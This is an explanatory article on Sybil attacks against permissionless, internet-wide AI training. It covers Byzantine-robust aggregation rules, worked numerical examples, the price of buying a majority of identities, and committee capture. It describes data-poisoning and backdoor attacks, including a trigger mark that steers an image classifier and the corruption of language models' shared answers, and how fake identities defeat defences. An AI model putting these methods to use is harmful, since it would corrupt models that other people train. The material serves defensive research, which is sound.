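# Sybil attacks and the honest-majority assumption in permissionless AI training

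## What is a Sybil attack, and what makes a training run permissionless?

In a Sybil attack, one party takes part in a shared system under many identities, and so gains influence that the designers meant to divide among many parties. File-sharing networks, online polls, blockchains and projects that train AI models on strangers' computers all face this problem.

Such projects exist because training a large model normally takes a data centre with thousands of processors on very fast links, which few organisations can afford. Independent collaborators can instead pool their machines over long distances, which *SENTINEL* (2026) calls decentralised training. Some collaborators will send wrong or hostile results. Many methods for handling this assume that bad participants are a limited share of the total, often less than half. If accounts are easy to register, one person can create enough of them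 to make that assumption false.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur credits the name to Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research. It comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. An older term for the attack, "pseudospoofing", had circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list but never caught on. The extra identities are now called Sybils.

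### One round of training

Most pooled projects use data-parallel training, in which every worker (a participant that computes updates to the model) holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different portion of the data. All workers start each round with the same parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each worker runs some data through its copy and computes a gradient, which lists the direction to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The gradients are then combined into one, every worker applies the result, and the next round starts from the updated model.

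For a model with billions of parameters a gradient is billions of numbers long, and ordinary internet links cannot carry one after every step. Workers in internet-wide runs therefore train alone for a while and send only the total change, which engineers call a pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, define it for worker $r$ in round $t$ as

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

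where $\theta^{(t)}$ is the shared model at the start of the round and $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$ is the worker's own copy after $H$ local steps (30 in their case). Much the same team had written the combining step in general form a year earlier. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, give it as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

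Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $K$ the number of contributors and $w_k$ the weight given to contributor $k$. Plain averaging sets every $w_k$ to $1/K$. An attacker who wants to steer the model tries to gain more of the total weight.

Updates can be combined on one machine or across many. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a parameter server, a single machine that collects every update and sends back the new model, with All-Reduce, a family of procedures in which the workers do the averaging among themselves. In one version, each worker averages its own slice of the list and sends the result to the rest. No single machine then has to handle all the traffic, but no trusted machine sees all the updates either. Some projects also split the model itself into stages on different machines, since a very large model will not fit on one. Several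 workers usually still share each stage, and their updates have to be merged.

Besides workers, a run may have validators, participants that check or score the workers' updates and help decide which ones to use. It also needs a coordinator, which keeps the list of participants, sets the timing of each round and publishes the decisions. The coordinator may be a company's server, or a blockchain together with the software that reads it.

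The number of participants affects training at several points, most obviously when their updates are averaged. Suppose ten honest workers take part and an attacker joins with one account. If all accounts have equal weight, the attacker controls one eleventh of the update. With thirty accounts, the attacker controls three quarters of it, possibly without owning any more hardware. Some schemes weight workers by how much data they report having, but this helps little because participants declare these sizes themselves, as *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes.

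Accusations and votes also depend on counting identities. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, workers can flag an average suspiciously far from their own gradients, and more than half of them must do so to trigger a recheck. After each step, the protocol chooses validators from among the workers by a shared lottery, so an attacker's chance of being chosen equals its share of the identities. A malicious validator assigned to check an accomplice simply approves the work. Runs that pay contributors pay registered accounts, regardless of who controls them.

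### Byzantine workers and Sybils

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, through error or malice, and may collude with others. The definition deliberately covers both saboteurs and faulty graphics cards, so a method proved safe against sabotage is also safe against hardware faults. Gorbunov and colleagues even assume that Byzantine workers know everything about the run except the honest workers' private keys and the inner workings of the lottery.

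An identity is whatever the system counts as one participant, usually a registered account or a cryptographic key pair. A key pair consists of a public key, by which others recognise the holder, and a private key, with which the holder signs messages. Any computer can generate key pairs in bulk with almost no computation, so *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) models each player as owning a possibly infinite set of public keys generated in advance.

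"Byzantine" describes how badly a participant may behave, while a Sybil attack concerns how many participants one party can appear to be. A proof that a method survives any behaviour from a third of the workers therefore doesn't rule out an outsider posing as more than a third of them.

### Open to whom?

In a permissioned system, only participants approved by some authority can take part. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) formalizes this as a finite, known set of $n$ participants, each with exactly one identifier. "The adversary corrupts at most a fraction $\rho$ of participants" then means that it corrupts at most $\rho n$ of them.

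A permissionless system is open to anyone who meets its published technical or financial conditions, and nobody approves applicants or vets who they are. The conditions can still be demanding. Covenant-72B, a permissionless run, expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues wrote that a user could contribute to their smaller run without "approval, coordination, or identification".

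Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, identify three difficulties in moving from a permissioned to a permissionless setting. The designers do not know in advance who will take part or how many participants there will be, participants may come and go at any time, and each may operate under an unknown and unlimited number of identifiers. These difficulties are logically independent. For example, a project could restrict itself to fifty named universities, and so know all its participants, yet let each university open as many accounts as it liked. Only the last difficulty is the Sybil problem, but together the three can make a permissioned rule meaningless as well as unsafe. If a protocol moves forward when two thirds of the nodes agree, nobody can tell whether that threshold has been met without knowing how many nodes there are.

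Openness also comes in degrees. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden describe a category between systems with a fixed list of members and systems with no list. Systems in this category keep a public, changing list of identifiers, such as the keys whose owners have locked up some of the system's currency.

A training run can be permissionless in who may contribute updates, in who may judge them, or in both. Gauntlet, the scoring and payment scheme that Lidin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is much more open to contributors than to judges. Anyone can register as a worker and upload pseudo-gradients, but the validators who score them must put up stake, a deposit of tokens that they can lose for dishonest or faulty conduct. In the version that Lidin and colleagues ran, the validator with the largest stake chose the fifteen workers whose updates everybody then averaged. An attacker with a thousand worker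 accounts could therefore submit updates from all of them, but the accounts gave the attacker no say in the scoring.

Other designs also open validation to newcomers. Gorbunov and colleagues draw validators from the workers, so anyone who gets in as a worker may be chosen to validate. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tests a setting in which new identities can vote on whether to accept a candidate model, each starting with a middling reputation of 0.5. The classical guarantee for such votes assumes a fixed set of validators, fewer than a third of them faulty.

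### Douceur's argument

Douceur concluded in 2002 that a system with no central authority cannot work out which identities belong to the same party, except under conditions that large systems do not meet. He favored the defender by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography holds. Without a trusted agency, a participant can learn about a stranger only from its own tests or from the word of others it has already accepted.

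Two unknown identities can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a tester might send each identity a random number $y$ and ask it to find, within a time limit, values $x$ and $z$ such that a hash (a scrambling function whose output no one can predict without computing it) of $x$, $y$ and $z$ together ends in $n$ zero bits. The number of attempts needed to find an answer grows as $2^{n-1}$, while checking an answer requires computing the hash only once.

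The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass the test, so a party with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass it $\rho$ times, which is Douceur's first lemma. If the threshold is one graphics card, an attacker who rents 500 of them can pass as 500 participants. Even this limit holds only if the tests are simultaneous. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one identity after another, without limit. Douceur considered this problem insurmountable for computing speed and bandwidth. Storage tests can avoid it, because the tester can keep asking each identity for fresh excerpts of the data it is supposed to hold, but such a test ties up most of the disk space that the participant came to offer.

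Having existing members vouch for newcomers works no better. If a newcomer needs $q$ members to vouch for it, a group of attackers that controls $q$ identities can vouch for any number of others. The group can reach $q$ by having that many members or by having enough hardware to simulate the missing ones. And if the honest members do not all run their tests in the same time window, one attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of $q$ members. With 1,000 honest members and $q = 50$, that attacker can get 20 identities accepted. A system designed to tolerate faults in a third of its identities would then tolerate faults in only one in sixty of the actual parties.

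The number of identities stays limited only if all parties have nearly identical resources, everyone validates all identities at the same moment, and each newcomer must be vouched for by more identities than there are failures in the whole system. Douceur judged that, at large scale, these conditions can't be justified as assumptions or achieved in practice. The first seems especially unlikely to hold in AI training, where one volunteer may own a gaming card and another a rack of data-centre processors.

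The result applies only to systems that need to tell identities apart. Bitcoin, which came later, avoids that need by giving participants control in proportion to their computing power, however many names they use. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden credit it as the first demonstration that unknown parties can reach agreement under suitable assumptions.

A certifying authority, the exception Douceur allowed, has its own problems. Some systems rely on one implicitly. He cites a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature in the next version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party receives exactly one certificate. In practice, someone has to check applicants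 by hand or in person, then find and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker's crudest aim is to ruin the run. Under plain averaging, a single worker can do this without Sybils by sending an update large enough to drag the average wherever the worker likes. Lidin and colleagues prevent this by scaling all contributions to the same size before combining them. Other projects replace the average with a rule such as the median. Once no single update can do much harm, the attacker needs many updates, so false identities become valuable.

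A subtler attacker wants the model to work normally except for some hidden behaviour. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) describe such a backdoor attack on an image classifier. The attacker trains on pictures that carry a small mark, such as a square in one corner, all labelled as a class of the attacker's choosing. The finished model then assigns any picture with the mark to that class. Sybils help the poisoned version spread faster. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied language models trained with a form of reinforcement learning in which participants share written answers instead of gradients. It found that within 20 iterations an attacker could corrupt more than 60% of the answers produced by honest participants' models.

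When a run pays for contributions, an attacker may want the money and not care about the model. Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to get paid without doing the work. A participant can copy someone else's pseudo-gradient and submit it before the round closes, or register several times and upload the same result under each name.

Finally, an attacker may try to get honest workers expelled, which raises its own share of those who remain. One way is to accuse them falsely. In the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient, and the accuser is banned if the gradient was correct. For offences that only one worker can see, the protocol lets any worker expel any other, but the worker who does so must leave too. With a closed list of workers, this is safe against a minority of attackers, because their share of the remaining workers falls each time one of them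 leaves with an honest worker. But if the attacker can rejoin under a new key, it loses almost nothing by removing an honest worker this way.

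## What do Byzantine-robust training methods promise?

Byzantine-robust training methods promise that a run will still learn from its honest workers when a limited number of others send whatever they like. Most of these methods change only one step of the round, replacing the server's averaging of updates with a robust aggregation rule whose result a few bad updates cannot move far. The server doesn't know which workers are bad. It has only the vectors that all the workers sent and, usually, $B$, the maximum number of bad workers that the designers expect among the $n$ taking part.

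In a small example for comparing the rules, ten honest workers estimate the gradient for one parameter and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. The server should output their mean, 1.0. Every attacker sends −5.

### Averaging and a single bad worker

One attacker pulls the mean from 1.0 down to about 0.45. An attacker who knows what the others sent can do much more damage. It can send −65 to make the mean exactly −5, or −10 to make the mean zero, which stops the parameter from moving.

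Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted average has this weakness. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is worker $i$'s update and no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. An attacker in the last place who wants the result to be $U$ sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

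and the sum comes to $U$. The server could prevent this by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know who the attacker is.

Less extreme values also do damage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split a set of handwritten digits across 40 machines and mislabelled the data on two of them, so that every 0 was labelled 9, every 1 was labelled 8 and so on. The two machines computed their gradients as normal. When the machines' gradients were averaged, the mislabelling reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Two robust rules, the median and the trimmed mean, kept it at about 87%.

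### Krum

Instead of averaging, a server can adopt the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose two of twelve updates come from attackers, who send −65 and −5, bringing the mean of all twelve to −5. Because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks the attacker's −5.

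Their own rule, Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, leaves distant updates out of the comparison. The server gives each update a score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-B-2$ other updates nearest to $V_i$. It then adopts the update with the lowest score. With one attacker in the example, $n$ is 11 and each score covers eight neighbours. An honest 1.0 scores 0.08. The −5 has only honest values for neighbours and scores about 284, so Krum returns 1.0.

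The proof requires $2B + 2 < n$, and *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) still gives this condition for Krum, written as $n \ge 2B+3$. With ten honest workers, it allows seven attackers. Beyond that, attackers can start to act as one another's neighbours. If nine attackers send −5, each has the other eight as neighbours at distance zero and gets a perfect score of 0. Krum then returns −5, even though the attackers are still a minority. The original proof also requires the noise in honest gradients to be small relative to the true gradient, and this requirement gets stricter as the model grows.

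*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) scores each update against one more neighbour than Krum does and proves a guarantee for any $B$ below half of $n$. It also proves the first guarantee for MultiKrum, a variant that averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores and that practitioners had long preferred to Krum.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues took two rules from classical statistics and applied them to each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that the workers sent for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. It repeats this for every parameter:

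$$g_k = \operatorname{med}\{x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n\}$$

With one attacker, the median in the example stays at 1.0, and with nine it falls only to 0.8. With ten attackers, the two middle values are −5 and 0.8, so the median is −2.1, and with eleven it is −5.

For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values in the same way, drops a fraction $\beta$ from each end and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

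where $U_k$ is the set of values left for parameter $k$. With one attacker, the server drops the −5 and the honest 1.2, and the remaining nine values average 0.98. The fraction $\beta$ must be below one half and at least as large as the true share of bad workers. If the server drops three values from each end but faces four attackers, one −5 survives and the result falls to 0.2. Setting $\beta$ too high is safer, but the server then discards more honest work and the error bound loosens.

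The median has no such setting, although it still needs an honest majority. Krum does have one, since $B$ appears in its score. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore analyses Krum with two separate quantities, the true number of bad workers and the server's estimate of it. (Federated learning is distributed training in which phones, hospitals or other data holders keep their data and share only updates.)

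### Centered clipping

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all discard values. In centered clipping, introduced by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, the server keeps every update but limits how hard each one can pull. It starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's result, and measures the gap $d_i$ between each worker's update and that guess. The new guess is

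$$v' = v + \frac{s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots + s_n d_n}{n}, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert d_i\rVert \le \tau \\ \tau / \lVert d_i\rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of the current guess counts in full. If an update is farther away, the server shortens its difference from the guess to length $\tau$. Suppose the guess is 1.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The honest values all lie within 0.2 of the guess, and their differences from it cancel out. The attacker's value lies 6 below the guess, but the server counts it as only 0.5 below. Averaged over the eleven updates, that difference lowers the guess to about 0.95.

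The proof covers runs in which at most 10% of the workers are bad, which in the example allows one attacker (9%) but not two (17%). The bound is also very loose. After many steps the squared error is at most $4000\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the bad share and $\rho^2$ limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. For one attacker in the example, this permits an error of about 3, whereas the plain mean was off by only 0.55. Karimireddy and colleagues said they had not tried to optimise the constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments than the proof guarantees.

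The table shows each rule's output when every attacker sends −5, the server knows the exact number of attackers, and clipping takes one step from a guess of 1.0.

| Attackers | Mean | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 9 | −1.84 | −5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 10 | −2.0 | −5 | −2.1 | no values left | 0.75 |
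| 11 | −2.14 | −5 | −5 | no values left | 0.74 |

Clipping seems to withstand eleven attackers only because the server started from a perfect guess and took a single step. Ten honest workers can pull with a total force of at most 5, while eleven attackers pull with 5.5. If the server keeps repeating the step, the result drifts down to about −4.55, where it is so close to the attackers' value of −5 that their pull weakens to match the honest workers'.

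### A common measure of robustness

The early proofs measured success in different ways. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether the output pointed roughly along the true gradient, while Yin and colleagues bounded the error in the trained parameters. In 2023, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a measure that later work has widely adopted. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, write it as $(B, \kappa)$-robustness. A rule has this property if its output stays close to the average of the honest updates, whichever $n-B$ workers happen to be the honest ones. "Close" means that the squared distance is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of those updates. In symbols, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-B$ workers,

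$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the rule and $\bar{x}_S$ the average over the group. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. The honest values in the example have a variance of 0.012. When nine attackers push the median to 0.8, the squared error is 0.04, or 3.3 times that variance. To give a guarantee, $\kappa$ has to cover the worst possible inputs as well as this particular attack.

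Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{B}{n-2B}$$

The denominator is the number of honest workers minus the number of attackers. With ten honest workers, the floor on $\kappa$ rises from 0.11 with one attacker to 1 with five and 9 with nine, so the guarantee weakens well before it fails. With ten attackers, the denominator is zero and no finite $\kappa$ exists.

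By this measure, the trimmed mean has an advantage over Krum and the median because its $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero as the share of attackers does. The other two can miss the average of the honest updates even when every worker is honest. Bareilles and colleagues have since tightened the bounds on $\kappa$ for Krum. By their formulas, with one attacker among eleven workers, the smallest valid $\kappa$ is between 1 and 6.5 for Krum, and between 0.44 and 2.5 for MultiKrum when it averages the ten lowest-scoring updates. They leave equally precise values for the median and the trimmed mean as an open problem.

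The newer analysis also matters for large models. The 2018 theorem for the median by Yin and colleagues contains a term that grows with the ratio of parameters to workers. For the theorem to apply, a run would need several times more workers than the model has parameters, which is unrealistic for a language model. Allouah and colleagues removed this dependence from the robustness coefficients of the median and the trimmed mean.

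### Why half is the limit

Suppose the ten attackers stop sending identical values and instead spread them as widely as the honest workers' values, from −5.2 to −4.8. The server now receives twenty numbers in two equally tight clusters, one around 1.0 and the other around −5. If the cluster around 1.0 came from the honest workers, the right answer is 1.0.

Swapping the labels "honest" and "malicious" changes the right answer to −5, but the server still receives the same twenty numbers and computes the same output. That output must be at least 3 away from the right answer in one of the two cases. The attackers could also have put their cluster around −5,000, so no fixed bound on the error can hold. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help, because the same inputs produce each output with the same probability in both cases.

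The definition of $(B, \kappa)$-robustness leads to the same limit. It requires the output to be close to the average of every group of $n-B$ workers. When $B$ is half of $n$, two such groups can be completely separate, and attackers can push their averages as far apart as they wish. When $B$ is less than half of $n$, any two groups share at least $n-2B$ workers. Bareilles and colleagues rely on this overlap to prove that the output stays near the honest average.

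In statistics, a rule's breakdown point is the fraction of bad inputs at which it stops giving any guarantee. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest that any rule of this kind can reach. This limit applies only to rules that work from the updates alone. A server that has trusted test data, or can recompute a worker's result, has other evidence about which updates are honest.

### When honest workers' data differ

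So far the honest workers have nearly agreed, as they would if they all drew from the same data. If five of them instead train on English prose and send 0, while the other five train on computer code and send 2, their mean is still 1.0. But one attacker who sends 0 now brings the median down to 0, since six of the eleven values are 0. In the original example, a single attacker could not move the median at all. Here the attacker's update is also identical to five honest ones, so no inspection of the updates could expose it.

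Allouah and colleagues worked out what this means for a whole training run. Let $G^2$ limit the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their common mean. If the server uses a $(B,\kappa)$-robust rule for $T$ rounds, and each worker computes its gradient on all of its data, the final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

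Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest workers' average loss, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible loss, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. The left side is zero when the honest workers' gradients cancel out. More rounds shrink the last term but leave $4\kappa G^2$ unchanged. A better algorithm can reduce this error only so far, because earlier work showed that some error of order $(B/n)\,G^2$ is unavoidable.

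Allouah and colleagues reach that limit with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-B$ updates nearest to it, including itself. In the prose-and-code example, the six 0s become 0.8 and the five 2s become 1.0. The median is then 0.8 instead of 0.

Another option is to make the honest workers' data more alike. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every device gets a copy of the whole dataset, and the server assigns the devices overlapping portions of it in each round. This makes honest updates more similar, but the devices repeat much of each other's work. The method also needs a server that controls which data each device trains on, which isn't possible when hospitals or phone owners keep their data private.

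Even when all workers draw from the same data, robust rules can discard rare but useful information as if it came from an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest workers and no attackers, on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Each worker used one image per step. Most gradients came from the two most common digits, and with the median or Krum the model learned only those two, which capped its accuracy at about 75%. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. They warn that gradients in language tasks are often similarly skewed, so the result is relevant to training language models.

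### Small deviations that add up

An attacker who stays below the bound can still do harm by sending values that an honest worker might have sent. For example, five attackers could join the original ten workers and all send 0.8, the lowest honest value. Five attackers among fifteen workers satisfy every condition given above except the 10% limit for clipping. The plain mean would fall to 0.93, and all three robust rules would do worse. The trimmed mean would fall to 0.92 and the median to 0.9, while Krum would return 0.8 because the five attackers and the one honest worker who sent 0.8 form the tightest group.

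An error of 0.1 or 0.2 hardly matters while the true gradient is 1.0, because the model still moves in the right direction. Near the end of training, though, the true gradient approaches zero. Lowering every value in the example by 1.0 gives honest values between −0.2 and 0.2, attacker values of −0.2, and a median of −0.1. The model then keeps moving when it should stop, until it is far enough from the optimum for the honest gradients to cancel the attackers' bias.

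Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent this if it treats each round afresh and ignores what each worker sent before. For some training problems, such a rule leaves an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long the run continues. Here $\delta$ is the share of bad workers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in honest gradients, and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are all rules of this kind.

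Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Honest errors are random and largely cancel over the rounds, while a deliberate push in one direction does not. If the running average covers about ten rounds, the typical honest deviation in the example shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.035, and a worker who reports −0.2 every time begins to stand out. In tests with 25 workers training an image classifier, momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping gave the best results in nearly all cases. Five workers (20%) were bad in most of these tests and eleven (44%) in one, more than the 10% that the proof for clipping covers. Li, Liu and Yi apply a second running average to the first, which roughly halves the remaining variance but does not reduce the error caused by differences between workers' data.

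*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) targets collusion itself. Most Byzantine-robust rules treat similarity between updates as a sign of honesty, whereas defences against Sybils often treat it as a sign that one party sent them all. *PRODIGY* combines both ideas by favouring updates that lie near the bulk of the others, but lowering the score of any update whose closest neighbours are suspiciously alike. The five attackers who send 0.8 would score zero, as would the honest worker who sent the same value. Colluders can respond by adding a little noise to their copies. The server also needs to know $B$, which sets how many neighbours it examines.

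### What the guarantees take for granted

All these results assume a list of $n$ workers, of whom at most $B$ are bad. The designers have to supply $B$ from outside knowledge because they can't infer it from the updates. In the two-cluster example, the twenty numbers fit either assignment of the labels. Ergisi and colleagues state that, apart from the updates, their server can use only the number of workers and the number of bad ones. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* adds that the standard analyses of Krum and the trimmed mean assume a coordinator who receives all $n$ contributions.

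The list of workers also has to stay the same, because momentum exposes a persistent attacker only if it remains the same worker from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of workers can be bad in each round, their impossibility result extends to every algorithm, with or without memory. They call Sybil attacks a valid concern and suggest that a run could avoid them by registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with some form of identification.

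Recent designs for very large groups keep the same premise. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes an approximate median without a central server and was tested with up to a million participants. It assumes a fixed set of parties and a public-key infrastructure that authenticates their messages. It also assumes that the adversary controls fewer than a quarter of the parties and chooses them before the protocol starts. This limit is stricter than one half because the parties work in small, randomly drawn committees, and nearly all of these committees need a comfortable honest majority.

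In these proofs, $n$ and $B$ count updates received. Eleven values of −5 have the same effect on the median whether eleven companies sent them or one person did.

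## What happens to the guarantees when identities cost nothing?

The theorems about robust rules apply only if at most $B$ of the $n$ workers are bad. An attacker who can register workers for free can register more than $B$ bad ones, and the theorems then no longer apply to the run.

Suppose ten honest workers train with the trimmed mean, and the operators have allowed for three bad workers. An attacker registers twenty accounts, which all send very low values. The server now receives 30 updates where it expected at most 13. If it still drops three values from each end, 17 of the 24 values it averages come from the attacker. Dropping more values doesn't help. Even if the server drops 14 from each end, the most it can while leaving something to average, both remaining values are the attacker's. The operators may also see no reason to act, since the new accounts could belong to twenty volunteers.

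### The price of a majority

Let $h$ be the number of honest identities, $c$ the price of one more identity, and $M$ the attacker's budget. The attacker can afford $M/c$ identities, so the number $B$ that the designers had to supply from outside knowledge is really $M/c$. The bad share of all identities is

$$\delta = \frac{M/c}{h + M/c}$$

Solving for $M$ gives the cost of reaching any chosen share:

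$$M = c\,h\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

The table applies this to a run with 100 honest identities.

| Price per identity | One third bad | Half bad | 90% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.50 | $1 | $9 |
| $1 | $50 | $100 | $900 |
| $100 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

As $c$ goes to zero, so does the cost of any share below 100%. Recruiting more honest workers raises that cost only in proportion. With ten times as many, the attacker pays $10 for half of the identities at one cent each, and nothing if identities are free. When everyone pays the same price, half of the identities cost the attacker $c\,h$, which is exactly what the honest participants paid in total, so every volunteer also has to pay any price that deters attackers.

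The guarantee also weakens before the attacker holds half the identities, because the floor on the robustness coefficient rises to $M/(c\,h - M)$. With 100 honest identities and a price of $100 per identity, an attacker with $5,000 raises the floor to 1, and one with $9,000 raises it to 9.

In practice, $c$ can be as low as the near-zero cost of generating a key pair. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), an attacker may only need to register several fake clients that send identical or slightly modified updates.

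Transaction fees on a blockchain put a price on each identity, but it can be low. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* measured the computation needed to record a participant's update. At the prices it assumed, the fee comes to about $2.81 per participant per round on Ethereum and 1.4 cents on a rollup, a cheaper network that posts its records to Ethereum. If anyone could register, an attacker matching 100 honest workers with 100 fake identities would pay about $281 a round in fees on Ethereum, or $1.40 on the rollup.

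Another countermeasure in the 2025 survey is to limit how many new clients can join in each round, which delays an attacker. If a run with 100 honest workers admits five newcomers per round and the attacker takes every place, the attacker will have as many accounts as the honest workers after 20 rounds, and no honest newcomer will have been able to join during that time.

### Committees drawn from a false majority

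Some designs let a small, randomly drawn committee decide which updates to use. In *Holdout SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020), one random group of workers suggests updates and another votes on them. Each voter tests every suggestion on its own private data and votes for those that reduce the model's error most. An update's effect on error is better evidence than its distance from other updates, but the method still relies on counting votes.

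If a share $p$ of all identities is malicious, each seat goes to a malicious identity with probability $p$. A committee of seven has a malicious majority when at least four seats do, which happens with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{7-k}$$

This probability is about 13% when 30% of identities are malicious, 71% when 60% are, and 99.7% when 90% are. The formula treats the seats as independent draws, an approximation that *chainBoost* (2024), a design for blockchain-based resource markets, also uses for large pools. The exact figure differs slightly in a small pool. For example, with 15 Sybils and 10 honest workers, it is 74% instead of 71%.

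Even the 13% is too high for a run that draws a new committee every round, because the chance of at least one malicious majority in ten rounds is 74%. Designers therefore use larger committees. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) aims for a failure probability below $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, and uses 46 members in some of its experiments. By the binomial formula, 46 members are enough to meet that target if 10% of the pool is malicious. If 60% is malicious, the same committee has a malicious majority about 89% of the time, compared with 71% for a committee of seven. A larger committee is more likely to have the same majority as the pool, so it helps the defenders only while most of the pool is honest.

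Voting thresholds above one half have a similar problem. In Holdout SGD, a suggestion needs two thirds of the committee's votes if the designers expect a third of the workers to be malicious. If a third of the members really are malicious, a bad suggestion also needs votes from half of the honest members. But if Sybils make up 60% of the committee, a bad suggestion needs only one honest member in six. The honest members, with 40% of the votes, can't approve any suggestion on their own.

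Azulay and colleagues also describe a version without a central server, in which each worker uses its secret key to enter a lottery for seats, so every additional key gives its holder another chance to win one. They assume that all workers choose their keys before the run starts and that fewer than a third are malicious.

### Expelling honest workers

Once the attacker's identities are the majority, rules meant to remove attackers can remove honest workers. This also makes further attacks easier, because the attacker's share grows without any new identities. If 15 Sybils get five of ten honest workers expelled, their share rises from 60% to 75%.

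*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) shows how exclusion can become permanent. Its committee members approve or reject updates, and the workers with the best results form the next committee. If the first committee has an honest majority, that majority rejects malicious updates, so no attacker gets a seat on the next committee or, by the same argument, on any later one. But if attackers gain a majority once, they can approve only each other's work and keep the seats among themselves. The paper considers a strategy in which attackers behave well until they hold half the seats. It calculates that this has a noticeable chance of success only when more than half of all nodes are malicious, but an attacker with free identities can meet that condition.

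*A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (2021) proposes a similar design, which scores each worker by comparing its gradient with those of the committee. It warns that if the highest-scoring workers always form the next committee, the initial members completely determine the direction in which the model learns. Under that rule, workers whose gradients are far from the committee's are excluded from both the update and the next committee, and when fake identities form the majority, the excluded workers are the honest ones.

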